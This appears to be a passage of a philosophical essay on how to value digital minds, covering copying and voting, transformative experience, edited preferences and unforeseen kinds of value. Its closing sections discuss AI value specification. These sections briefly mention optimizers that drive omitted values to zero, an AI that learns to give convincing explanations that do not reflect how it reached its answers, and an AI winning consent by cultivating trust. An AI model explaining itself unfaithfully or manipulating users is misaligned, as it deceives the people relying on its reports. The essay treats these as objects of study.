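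### Money and votes for copies

A group's claim on resources can grow with its numbers even if no one is trying to maximise welfare. Suppose a state divides 3,000 units of income equally among 1,000 people, each of whom needs 1 unit to survive. If a million digital minds join them, everyone's share falls to about 0.003 units. A digital mind that needs 0.001 units can live comfortably on this, but the humans will starve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such a society must either treat humans more generously than digital minds with equal moral status or restrict how fast those minds can reproduce.

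They suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. To support such limits, they imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and expect that human societies would then restrict reproduction. This argument applies familiar considerations to a new case. It is persuasive when the copies have just been made, but less so a century later, when a thousand copies may have become very different adults who still share one vote.

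Knowing that each copy has a good life doesn't help to decide which voting rule the society should use. A welfarist would choose the rule that led to the highest welfare, and so would have to predict how the whole society would behave under each rule. Someone who thinks political equality is valuable in itself must instead decide what equality requires when voters can create other voters.

A compromise may avoid some of these choices. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple total view, humanity should give up all its resources to super-beneficiaries and perish once it is no longer useful. But giving humans 0.01% of the resources would reduce the total value by only about 0.01% on that view. They think this could also be at least 90% as desirable to ordinary humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the future so wealthy. People could support such a division without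 agreeing on how to add up welfare, but they would still have to decide how many copies to make with the other 99.99%.

### Which views work from lives alone

If total, critical-level or prioritarian utilitarianism is true, we can work out the value of a digital society from the welfare of each life in it, using a rule that applies to each life separately. On the total view, we need only the welfare levels. On the critical-level view, we also need the critical level, which matters a great deal for copies. A million copies at welfare level 6 add a million to the society's value if the critical level is 5 and subtract a million if it is 7. On the prioritarian view, we need to know how quickly the value of extra welfare declines, including at levels far above any human life.

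Views on which averages, population size or unequal welfare matter can also derive a society's value from its members' lives, but only by considering all the lives together. To apply such a view, people would need to know the welfare of everyone it counts, perhaps including the dead. They would also need a rule for combining these welfare levels, and they would have learned its shape from populations much smaller and less unequal than the digital one. In Sider's rule, for example, setting *r* to 1.01 or 1.0001 gives similar values for ten people at welfare level 8, about 76.5 and 80, but very different values for a million people at that level, 808 and about 80,000.

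If variety or Taylor's social goods have value of their own, judging each life separately would not be enough to evaluate a society. People would also have to compare the lives with one another and judge the practices that connect them, and a society of merging copies might have practices that no human society has had.

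## Judging options that change the judge

Whichever rule people use to value a society, they must know how good its members' lives are. Someone could learn what it is like to merge with copies of oneself every evening by becoming a mind that does so. But they would have to decide whether to become one before they knew what it was like, and the change might alter their values.

The philosopher L. A. Paul drew wide attention to such choices with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Her later summary, *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), distinguishes two effects. An experience is epistemically transformative if it is of a new kind for the person and teaches them what it is like, which they could not have learned any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes a core preference or how the person defines themselves. Strictly, Paul calls an experience transformative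 only if it has both effects and the personal change results from the epistemic one.

A first taste of durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive, normally teaches people what a new experience is like but doesn't change what they care about. Having a child often does both, since new parents discover a bond they had never felt and may then care less about their careers. Becoming a vampire would certainly do both. In Paul's story, Dracula offers a human immortality, and every vampire the human consults recommends it, including an old friend who once found the idea of drinking blood disgusting. The friend adds that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one.

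### Paul's argument

On the usual picture of a responsible choice, a person imagines each possible future, estimates how good and how likely it is, and picks the option with the best prospects. Paul argues that this procedure breaks down:

1. To choose rationally in this way, a person must assign values to the possible outcomes.
2. When the choice turns on what a life would be like, these include subjective values, which depend on what it is like to live each outcome.
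3. To assign a subjective value, the person must know what the outcome would be like for them, which means being able to imagine it from the inside.
4. Nobody can know what a radically new kind of experience is like before having it.
5. So a person facing such an experience cannot assign the value, and cannot choose rationally on that basis.

A reviewer of *Transformative Experience* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* named this "the argument from radical ignorance". The argument depends mainly on its fourth step, a version of which Yuri Cath calls the "Knowledge Premise" in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*. Paul supports this step by asking readers to describe the colour of the sky without using colour words. She thinks complex experiences are hard to describe too. Being in love involves sensations, beliefs and desires, but nobody can separate out what the sensations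 contribute and describe it.

If Paul is right, someone could list all the pleasures, friendships and memories in a merged mind's life and still not know how good that life is to live. Premise 1 of the argument for decomposition, that people can describe every option completely in familiar terms, would then fail wherever how a life feels affects its value.

Some critics reject the picture of choice that Paul starts from. Villiger (2024) reports in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that many decision theorists require only that preferences be consistent, and do not ask where they came from. Others ask only whether the chosen act maximised expected utility. On that view, a couple who tried for a baby because it rained on a birthday could have chosen rationally. Neither view helps a person who wants to know which option to prefer.

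### Treating one's own utilities as uncertain

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew accepts that people must deliberate and offers a way to do it. A person who doesn't know how much they would value an outcome can treat its utility like any other unknown fact and give a credence, or degree of belief, to each hypothesis about what that utility is.

Suppose a woman is 60% confident that being a parent would have a utility of 10 for her and 40% confident that it would have a utility of −5. Staying as she is has a utility of 3. The expected utility of becoming a parent is

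0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 6 − 2 = 4

so she should have the child. She doesn't need to know what parenthood feels like, only how likely she is to value it at each level. The answer does depend on those credences. If her confidence in the good outcome fell below about 53%, she should stay as she is.

Paul objects that such a choice would be inauthentic, because the credences come from other people's reports rather than from the woman's own view of her future. Pettigrew replies that she consults those reports to learn about herself. If 70% of a large random sample of people like her place a high value on being a parent, she might reasonably be 70% confident that she would too. She would abandon that estimate if she learned that the respondents differed drastically from her in all their other values, which shows that she was not just deferring to the majority.

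Choosing the right people to consult can be hard even in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example based on Sarah Moss's work. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know which figure applies to her. Still, she can look among billions of parents for ones who resemble her.

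No such group exists for a kind of mind nobody has ever had. Pettigrew points out that a person always knows the list of possible utilities, because it is the list of all numbers. The difficulty is spreading credence over that list without evidence, and small differences in the spread can determine the choice. Suppose the figures of 10 and −5 described merging with a copy, and someone added a 1% chance that the merged life would be a torment worth −1,000. The expected utility would drop from 4 to 0.99 × 4 − 10 = −6.04. With a 1% chance of bliss worth 1,000 instead, it would rise to 13.96, and nobody has grounds for preferring either addition.

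People who had merged could describe the experience, but the first reports would come from volunteers who had wanted to merge and whose values had since changed. Paul raises the same doubt about vampires, who might be enthusiastic because the bite changed their desires.

Even when testimony is reliable, it doesn't support decomposition. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everybody enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they see. A person can rationally choose to look, but only because others have already judged the experience as a whole. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, they also argue that new experiences resemble familiar ones closely enough to give people partial knowledge of them. That argument could apply to something nobody has tried.

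### Whether the feel of an experience has to be known

In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson question how much the feel of an outcome matters. They describe a "texture fetishist", for whom an outcome's value depends almost entirely on what it feels like to experience it. Most people are not like this, as the experience machine thought experiment also suggests, and they can often decide on other grounds. Someone offered immortality by Dracula knows that vampires live on human blood, and that may be reason enough to refuse.

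In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) argues that if an experience's subjective value depends on how a person responds to it, they need to know only that they will like it, not what it is like. The value might instead depend on the experience's intensity, as some of Paul's remarks suggest. Bykvist finds this implausible even for wine, which doesn't improve every time one of its flavours gets stronger, because its quality depends more on how well the flavours balance.

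Villiger defends Paul by arguing that the unknown feel of an outcome could always be good or bad enough to outweigh everything known about it. This is plausible when only the chooser's own good is at stake, as with the 1% chance of torment. It is much less plausible in the vampire case, because an unimaginably good life for one person would not obviously justify drinking other people's blood. Familiar moral features may therefore be enough to decide some choices about new kinds of mind, particularly when a project would harm others or use someone without consent.

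Paul accepts that people can sometimes know an experience's value without being able to imagine it. If science clearly predicts that heroin will make a person's life worse, they can refuse it rationally and authentically. For most other cases, she suggests choosing on the basis of revelation, by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Bykvist thinks this is a sensible reason to try durian but would sound frivolous as a reason to go to war. Revelation also gives little guidance to someone choosing between two transformations, such as merging with a copy and gaining a magnetic sense, because either would reveal something new.

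### The missing shade of blue

*What Imagination Teaches* (Kind 2018) gives the most direct defence of decomposition for experiences. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can imagine a hike to an oasis fairly well by adding to, subtracting from and modifying what they remember. Kind calls this imaginative scaffolding. She thinks people can also use it to imagine parental love, starting from their love for parents, friends, partners and pets. Most people's failure to do so is weak evidence against this, since imagining is a skill and few people try for more than a few minutes. The animal scientist Temple Grandin, for example, tested cattle-handling equipment in her imagination from a cow's point of view, and once built, it worked as she had predicted.

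Kind argues against a tradition that includes David Lewis, who wrote that having an experience is "the best way or perhaps the only way" to learn what it is like. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) treats this knowledge as the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, not as knowledge of a fact. Kind reverses the usual order and holds that a person can sometimes learn what an experience is like by first managing to imagine it.

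An example from David Hume supports her. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume holds that people build complex ideas from simple ones, and that each simple idea copies an earlier impression. He can imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls because he has seen gold, rubies and cities, but he can't form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without tasting one. He then describes an exception, a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays the other shades before him in order from deepest to lightest, the man will notice a gap where the missing shade belongs, and Hume thinks the man can fill it from his own imagination.

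If so, the man has two of Lewis's three abilities before he has the experience. He can imagine the shade and would presumably recognise it, though he can't remember it. Lewis's "perhaps" allows for this, and Hume thought the case too unusual to overturn his general rule. But the missing shade is a case of interpolating between known shades, and many new experiences may resemble it. Someone who knows green and red grapes can make a reasonable guess about yellow ones.

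Suppose instead that the missing blue is deeper than any the man has seen. He would have to extend the series past its end, just as people would to imagine a pleasure more intense than any human has felt. This works only if the series continues in the same way, which the shades he knows don't guarantee. A person born blind faces a harder problem, because extending a series of sounds or textures never produces blue. Judging sight would require what Ord calls hyperpolation, since sight adds a dimension missing from all the person's experiences.

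Kind concedes that scaffolding may fail here. Her main example comes from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black and white room and is about to see red. Kind adds that people probably can't imagine having an electromagnetic sense either. She offers one hope, taken from Paul Churchland. Untrained listeners hear a chord as an undivided whole, but trained musicians hear its notes and can imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of them. If colours have a similar hidden structure, Mary might be able to build red from what she knows. Kind admits that this involves "a lot of 'ifs'".

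Some altered minds would be partly like unfamiliar chords made of familiar notes. A person can imagine remembering a year in Lisbon or a year in Oslo, but it is harder to imagine remembering both as the same year, with each memory equally one's own. It isn't clear that any modification of the two familiar memories would produce the combined one.

A person who imagines merging also cannot check beforehand whether they have imagined it correctly. Grandin could test what she imagined by building her equipment and watching the cattle use it. Kind reports that some members of her audiences said they had worked at imagining parental love in advance and had got it about right, but they could say so only after becoming parents.

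Studies of ordinary life give mixed evidence about how well people anticipate transformative outcomes. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about such outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people who imagine having those conditions. This gap matters for the health values discussed earlier, many of which come from members of the public imagining such states. It has at least two possible explanations: healthy people may picture the life wrongly, or patients may have come to judge it by different standards. Imagining the life more accurately would remove only the part of the gap that comes from picturing it wrongly.

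### When a familiar experience transforms someone

Randell (2023) argues in *Familiar transformative experiences* that familiar kinds of experience, as well as new ones, can transform a person. In one of her examples, Sally has tried several courses of therapy without success. Encouraged by new friends, she tries once more, works through many of her problems and feels like herself again. In another, Patrick has lived alone before, but doing so after a long relationship ends feels different. It teaches him the value of independence and makes him more confident.

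One could object that these experiences are new after all, if "effective therapy" is a different kind of experience from ordinary therapy. Randell replies that someone who knows unsuccessful therapy is hardly unable to imagine successful therapy in the way Mary is unable to imagine red. Randell thinks the change comes from Sally's life outside therapy, and from what Sally can now notice and learn.

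These cases make prediction harder, however one classifies them. A complete record of what therapy is like would not have predicted its effect on Sally, because the effect depended on her friends. The experience interacted with the state of the person having it. People can learn about this interaction, since researchers have linked encouragement from friends to better results in therapy. No one has comparable evidence about which friendships, memories or expectations would make merging good for one mind and disastrous for another. Even after ten successful mergers, the eleventh could transform a mind in a way the others did not.

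### Whose values should judge an altered mind

Even a person who knew exactly what an altered life would be like might value it differently before and after the alteration. In Pettigrew's example, somebody who now prefers time with friends knows that adopting a child would make them prefer time with family. Their present values favour not adopting, but if they adopt, their later values will favour having adopted.

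Digital minds would make this problem more acute, because an operator could edit their preferences directly. Suppose Mara is a digital mind who loves her friends and is halfway through writing a novel. Her operator offers an edit that would make her indifferent to both, devoted to sorting invoices and delighted to have had the edit. Her values before and after might be:

| | Life without the edit | Life with the edit |
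|---|---|---|
| Mara's present values | 5 | −10 |
| Her values after the edit | −5 | 10 |

By her present values, Mara should refuse, since refusing is worth 5 and accepting is worth −10. Deciding by present values protects her from the operator, but it would also stop Pettigrew's would-be parent from adopting, and it treats whatever someone happens to value today as the final standard.

The alternative is to judge each life by the values she would have while living it. She would rate her life at 5 with her current values and at 10 after the edit, so by this standard she should accept. But any edit passes this test if it makes her enthusiastic enough about the result. The operator could replace the invoices with counting blades of grass, or with recommending the edit to other minds, and the score would still be 10.

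Pettigrew proposes a mixture. Each moment of a person's life has a local utility function, *lu*, which measures how much the person values outcomes at that moment. The utility that guides the decision is a weighted sum:

u = β₁·lu₁ + β₂·lu₂ + … + βₙ·luₙ

where each *β* is the weight given to one moment, past, present or future. If Mara gives half the weight to her unedited values and half to her edited ones, the edit scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0. That is less than 5, so she refuses. If her unedited values get only a fifth of the weight, the edit scores 6 and she accepts. The two options tie when those values get a quarter.

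The operator can defeat the even split by making the edited Mara more enthusiastic. If she would rate her new life at 30, the edit scores 10 and wins. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew tries to put different selves' utilities on a common scale. If that scale stopped at 10 for every self, extra enthusiasm would no longer help. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether anyone can make such comparisons successfully. Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like strangers whose interests must be balanced.

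Putting Mara's unedited and edited values on a common scale doesn't determine how much weight each gets. Weighting every year of life equally may seem fair, but if she has lived for ten years and would live for ninety more after the edit, her unedited values get only a tenth of the weight. The edit then scores 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and she accepts. If subjective years count, the operator can shift the weights further by running her faster after the edit.

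Mara could instead give less weight to selves whose values differ more from her present ones. Pettigrew sees the appeal of this because it lets a left-wing voter discount the opinions of a right-wing future self. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who feared that inheriting a fortune would corrupt him and asked his wife to regard him as dead if he lost his ideals. This weighting would protect Mara, but Pettigrew warns that it can make people parochial. A would-be parent, for example, would ignore the values they might hold as a parent merely because those values are different.

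The operator might also evade this rule by making the edit in a hundred small steps, each producing a Mara who is almost the same as the one before and therefore counts almost in full. Mara could refuse the first step if she foresaw the rest. But people often change in small steps without foreseeing the result, as when a relationship reshapes someone over decades.

Asking Mara which values she wants to have doesn't settle whether the edit is good, because these higher-order preferences change too, as Pettigrew notes. She now values caring about her friends, but after the edit she would value not caring about them. Her approval then can't be independent evidence that the edit was good, because the operator's edit also produced that approval.

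Doctors face a version of this problem when a person writes instructions refusing treatment if they develop dementia, and later seems content with the life they had dreaded. Villiger reports an argument that such instructions carry little moral weight, since the person didn't know what the disease would be like or how it would change their preferences. But a rule that the later self always prevails would also require accepting Mara's edit. Anyone who wants to honour the contented patient's preferences and reject the edit needs to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

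The most promising difference is in how the values changed. In Paul's strict sense of transformation, people come to care about new things because they have discovered something, as parents may when they bond with a child. Mara's edit changes what she cares about without any discovery. People also have long experience of distinguishing education from brainwashing, and they could apply it here. But the operator could give her a carefully chosen series of real experiences that led to the same love of invoices. Discovery would then be hard to distinguish from manipulation, even if each experience was familiar and harmless.

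A mind created from scratch has no earlier self for its designers to consult. They might give it a single wish, such as that at least fourteen stars exist, and a deep satisfaction with having that wish. The mind would then approve of their choice, but before it exists, only other people's values are available for judging whether to create it.

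## Whether a new whole could have a kind of value no familiar thing has

Before a mind exists, people can judge it only by the features they already know. According to premise 1 of the argument for decomposition, those features are enough. The premise is false if the mind's life would have a new kind of value, one that is neither a familiar feature nor an interaction among familiar features.

### Interactions and new kinds

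Suppose people know enough about copying and merging to expect a society with both to be worth 12. Once some of them have lived in one, they rate it at 30. The extra 18 might come from an interaction between copying and merging, in which case the list of features stays the same and people correct the rule by adding a term for the two together. Or merging might produce a quality of experience nobody has had before, Q, which is worth the extra 18.

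The rating of 30 doesn't show which explanation is right. The two explanations would have different implications if an engineer found a way for copies to merge without Q. Two societies would then have the same entry for every familiar feature, but one would be worth 30 and the other 12. A rule that uses only those entries must give both societies the same value, so it would be wrong about at least one of them, however many interaction terms it has. No list of features drawn up in advance can therefore account for a new kind of value, though it can still account for an unforeseen interaction. People could add Q to the list after meeting it, but if there might always be another new kind of value, no finite list would be complete.

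A defender of premise 1 could propose a more detailed list of features. The two societies presumably differ physically somewhere, and a record of every particle would include the difference. Q would then count as an enormously complicated interaction among particles. But no two societies would match on such a list, so verdicts on old cases would be no guide to new ones. The premise is useful only if people can judge by the listed features.

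Philosophers draw a similar line between two kinds of emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. His example of weak emergence is the glider, a pattern that forms in a grid of cells obeying a few simple rules. Few people who read the rules would expect gliders, but anyone patient enough could deduce them from the rules. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also recognises a weak and a strong form, and holds that only the weak one is compatible with physicalism, roughly the view that physical facts fix all the others.

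An unforeseen interaction is like a glider in the Game of Life if it follows from a rule people already know. A new kind of value is more like strong emergence, because it could not be deduced from the familiar features at the lower level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes an older, different definition from C. D. Broad, who in 1925 called a whole's properties emergent if nobody could deduce them from complete knowledge of its parts "in isolation or in other wholes". By that test, an interaction that occurs in only one kind of whole is emergent even if it involves no new feature, while an interaction that people can learn from other combinations is not. Broad's test therefore identifies threats to premise 3, about the rule of combination, as well as to premise 1.

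### Consciousness and posthuman lives

Consciousness is the best evidence that new kinds of value are possible. Chalmers considers it the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. If he is right, the world has gained a new kind of value at least once, because a full physical inventory of the Earth before the first conscious animal would have included no suffering or delight, and nobody could have deduced from it what they are like.

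One instance shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely to happen again. People today also know consciousness from their own case, which the imagined compiler of that inventory did not. Chalmers thinks that an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce every other high-level fact, including those of biology and economics. If value follows from these facts too, a new kind of value would have to come from a new kind of experience. New voting rules or faster computers would produce a new kind of value only if they changed what experiences were possible.

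Even a new kind of experience may have a familiar kind of value. Durian tastes unlike any other food, but someone who loves it gets pleasure from it, and pleasure is a familiar kind of value.

There is also a historical reason not to treat surprise as a sign of strong emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that emergentism lost popularity soon after Broad wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry weakened the boundaries between levels that had seemed separate.

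*Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom 2008) argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very worthwhile. It defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, such as healthspan or cognition (which includes the ability to appreciate music, humour and mathematics), far beyond what any human could now reach without new technology. Much of this extends familiar goods, so it bears on whether people know what a thousand healthy years would be worth (premise 2), not on whether their list of value-relevant features is complete.

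In an earlier essay, "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom made the bolder suggestion that people may lack the faculties needed to appreciate some posthuman values, just as chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human. A person with no musical sense is a closer analogy, because they can discuss what they are missing. They hear a string quartet as a series of scraping noises, though they can see that it moves other people. But they may already know beauty from paintings, and then music would give them a familiar value in an unfamiliar form. It is hard to find a human example that is clearly a new kind of value and not a new source of an old one.

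In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) replies to Bostrom that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is better than being human, and finds the argument for its superiority badly deficient. New kinds of value make that argument harder to complete, because nobody can cite a value as a reason to think posthuman lives are better until someone can appreciate it.

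### What the ants could not have wanted

Conitzer makes the case through seven imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could never grasp the idea of an anteater farm. In another, the humans may only give information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain the fungus that is destroying the colonies. In a third, the humans may act only in ways ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the others but may not use an antifungal drug.

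In these stories the ants don't understand the means, but their existing concerns still determine what the means are worth. An antifungal drug is good for ants because it keeps colonies alive, and anteater farms are bad because some of the anteaters eat ants before the humans can spear those anteaters. A human could reach both conclusions by decomposition without the ants understanding either.

The sixth memoir comes closer to a conflict over ends. The humans treat the Ant Hill as a sacred concept that nobody may modify, and they fill other planets with laboratories to protect it. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to those planets, even if that required slightly different hills.

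The strongest evidence for new kinds of value comes from goods that ants have no version of, such as friendship and string quartets. Nothing in an ant's concern for food, nest and colony implies that either is worth anything. If some of a superintelligence's options are as far outside human concerns as a quartet is outside an ant's, a list of human concerns would omit the most important thing about those options.

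But people may differ from ants in having a rich conscious life at all, and a superintelligence would not necessarily add anything comparable. Conitzer finds it implausible that human intelligence is near a ceiling, given how recently humans appeared, but greater intelligence may not bring new kinds of value. Chess programs play far better than people, and players still admire the programs' games for familiar qualities such as beauty and surprise.

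### Underlying facts and past novelties

People who reject new kinds of value can point out that a society's value depends on other facts about it. For a merging society, many of those facts are easy to state, such as how long its members live, what they remember and whether they are afraid.

But people may be able to state the facts without being able to deduce the value from them. Chalmers accepts that a person's brain state determines their conscious state by a law of nature, but denies that anyone could deduce the experience from the physical facts. Similarly, a complete circuit diagram of a merged mind might settle whether the mind has Q without allowing anyone to deduce that Q is good.

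Past novelties provide more direct evidence. Cities brought together trade, safety, crowding and disease, all of which people had met on a smaller scale in villages. When the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, people argued about health, sexual morality, family size and women's freedom. In 1968 Pope Paul VI condemned artificial contraception for separating sexual union from procreation. The two sides weighed these concerns very differently, but neither needed a new kind of value to state its case.

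Film was a harder case. In 1915 the US Supreme Court ruled that free speech protections did not cover films. It grouped them with the theatre, the circus and other shows, and called exhibiting them "a business, pure and simple". The court reversed itself in 1952, recognising film as an important medium for communicating ideas.

A sceptic can object that people fitted the familiar descriptions to these novelties after the event. We can check this against what people said early on. The familiar descriptions of contraception hold up well, because people still cite the concerns of the 1960s. With film, the court knew about pictures, stories and audiences but still missed much of what mattered. It later corrected the mistake using another familiar concept, the communication of ideas, so the list of values seems to have been adequate, though the description of film was wrong. We cannot check the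 early cities, because nobody recorded their expectations.

The sceptic's worry is still partly justified. If the novel or the symphony introduced a new kind of value centuries ago, that value is now on everyone's list of kinds of value and looks as though it had always been there. So we can't use today's list to show that earlier lists were complete.

These novelties also left human minds largely unchanged. Film, for example, relied on the sight, emotions and interest in stories that audiences already had. The record is good evidence that existing concerns cover new machines and institutions, but weak evidence about minds with new senses or merged memories.

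### Whether an inaccessible value could be a human one

Some philosophers think value depends on what people would endorse. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if people would want to want it once they were as fully acquainted with it as imagination allows. On such a view, a good that people could never appreciate is not a human value, so a list of human values can be complete without it.

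In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from Lewis's theory. On his view, if people would want Q after getting to know it, Q is already one of their values, although they can't yet tell. Which of them is right about a particular Q depends on what getting to know it involves. If someone could experience Q for an afternoon and then return to ordinary life with their other values intact, their endorsement would be good evidence that Q had been a human value all along, and premise 1 would be false. But if appreciating Q requires rebuilding the mind that judges it, the endorsement comes from the rebuilt mind, much as Mara's approval of sorting invoices came from her operator's edit. Q would then not count as a human value, and the list could still be complete.

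The endorsement view therefore rules out some new kinds of value, but not those that people could come to appreciate while remaining themselves. Moral realists would not accept the view, because they believe that some things are good whether or not anyone would endorse them. Conitzer notes that realists may feel more comfortable leaving the future to a superintelligence, which could find out what is right. He then asks whether people would accept the answer if it were to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards. If the lizards' lives had a new kind of value, human judgments might not reflect it. An observer could still predict what people would say about the lizards, because a value that nobody can detect would not affect their judgments.

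### Leaving one dimension out

*Value is Fragile*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), argues that omitting even one dimension of value from a list can ruin the outcome when a powerful system optimises for everything else. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discovery, would give itself the feeling and discover nothing. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether that is possible. *Complexity of value*, a page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, compares such omissions to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the friend.

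The comparison assumes that values work like telephone numbers. If ten equally important goods added up, bringing nine to their best and leaving the tenth unchanged would preserve most of the value. In Yudkowsky's examples, values combine more like numbers being multiplied, where a single zero makes the product zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that omitting attributes from an objective can be ruinous even when the values of the attributes simply add. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot optimises only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. One example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four levels, and the squares of the levels can total at most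 100.

Suppose the levels start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. A system that optimises all four reaches 5 for each, or 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement pushes both to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is worse than if the designers had changed nothing.

The general reason is that if an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use what this frees to raise an attribute on its list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. They also prove that overall value eventually falls below any given level if that minimum is low enough and if, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. These conditions matter because an omitted good that doesn't compete with the listed ones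 may survive.

The model assumes that the person already cares about every attribute and merely fails to mention some. Suppose the missing dimension is Q, which has been zero in every case people have judged. A system must choose one of three designs for a new mind:

| Design | Score on familiar features | Contribution of Q | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cheapest to please | 12 | −50 | −38 |
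| Strangest | 8 | +50 | 58 |

The system chooses the second design because it scores highest on the list. If Q could only be good, omitting it would deprive people of a benefit they had never had. If Q can also be bad, as a new form of suffering would be, the system may create large amounts of it, and this will not show up in the familiar scores.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its present level, which for Q is zero. This rules out the disaster but also the best design, much as Conitzer's humans protect the ant hill but never let the ants leave it. It is also hard to hold an attribute constant without knowing what it is, so the usual approach is to limit changes to the world as a whole.

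The other remedy is to let people revise the objective as the world changes. At each step, people give the robot a short list of what they care about most, and it makes only a small change before they update the list. Under further assumptions, including that the robot wastes no resources, each step is an improvement. But people must react faster than the robot changes the world. They must also notice when something they care about is at stake, and a merged mind's neighbours might not, because they might see nothing unusual about it.

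Yudkowsky writes that if things go right, the future will look like a galaxy of strange beings pursuing pleasures he can't begin to empathise with. But he holds that this future must still inherit human "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their values, because a change counts as an improvement only by some criterion, and he thinks the relevant criterion exists only in human brains. So he allows for new kinds of value that existing standards would approve, but not for those that only a rebuilt mind could appreciate.

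It is unclear how far those standards reach. According to a LessWrong page, evolution selected people for solving everyday problems, yet they went on to understand general relativity because finding the truth has a simple core that works on very different problems. The page argues that values have no such core. If so, a system could judge every familiar case well and still lack what it needs to judge Q.

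### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed statement of values, whether a reward function or a written constitution, can keep an increasingly capable AI aligned. He gives three reasons. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. And an AI changes the world it operates in, so any fixed encoding will eventually fail to fit situations the AI itself has created. He adds that the known remedies undermine one another. For example, gathering more data about choices only records more conflicts between values that have no common measure.

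The claim about new contexts bears most directly on premise 1 and is the easiest to doubt. Spizzirri says that concepts change their meaning in new contexts, so new preference data doesn't help, because people express it in the old vocabulary. One of his two main examples is transparency. An AI trained to explain itself clearly may learn to give convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. The concept then splits into clear explanation and faithful explanation, and he claims this distinction did not exist when the developers encoded the value.

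But people have long known the difference between a plausible excuse and a true reason. His other example, consent that an AI obtains by cultivating a user's trust, raises an equally old problem. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a woman who had given her property to the head of her religious sisterhood. The judges recognised that such a relationship could undermine her consent, although most of them held that she had waited too long to reclaim the property. The same objection applies to an AI that befriends millions of users and obtains their consent this way, although the scale is new.

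In both examples, then, developers wrote down less than people already meant. "Explicit approval" was a poor definition of consent before anyone built an AI, and a fuller description in familiar terms would have covered the new case. Spizzirri needs the stronger claim that every fixed encoding will fail, even one that records every distinction people can draw. Only something like Q would show this, and he gives no example of it.

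The objection doesn't undermine his practical advice, because developers never write down everything people mean. He sees the problem as "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. An open specification would let both the objective and the concepts behind it change while the system operates. Spizzirri grants that an undiscovered closed method might work, that open ones may be impossible to build, and that values that keep developing could drift away from human values or be manipulated.

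With an open specification, people could add Q to the list as soon as somebody noticed it. But the merged minds themselves might be the first to notice it, and by then people would already have used a list without Q in deciding to create them.
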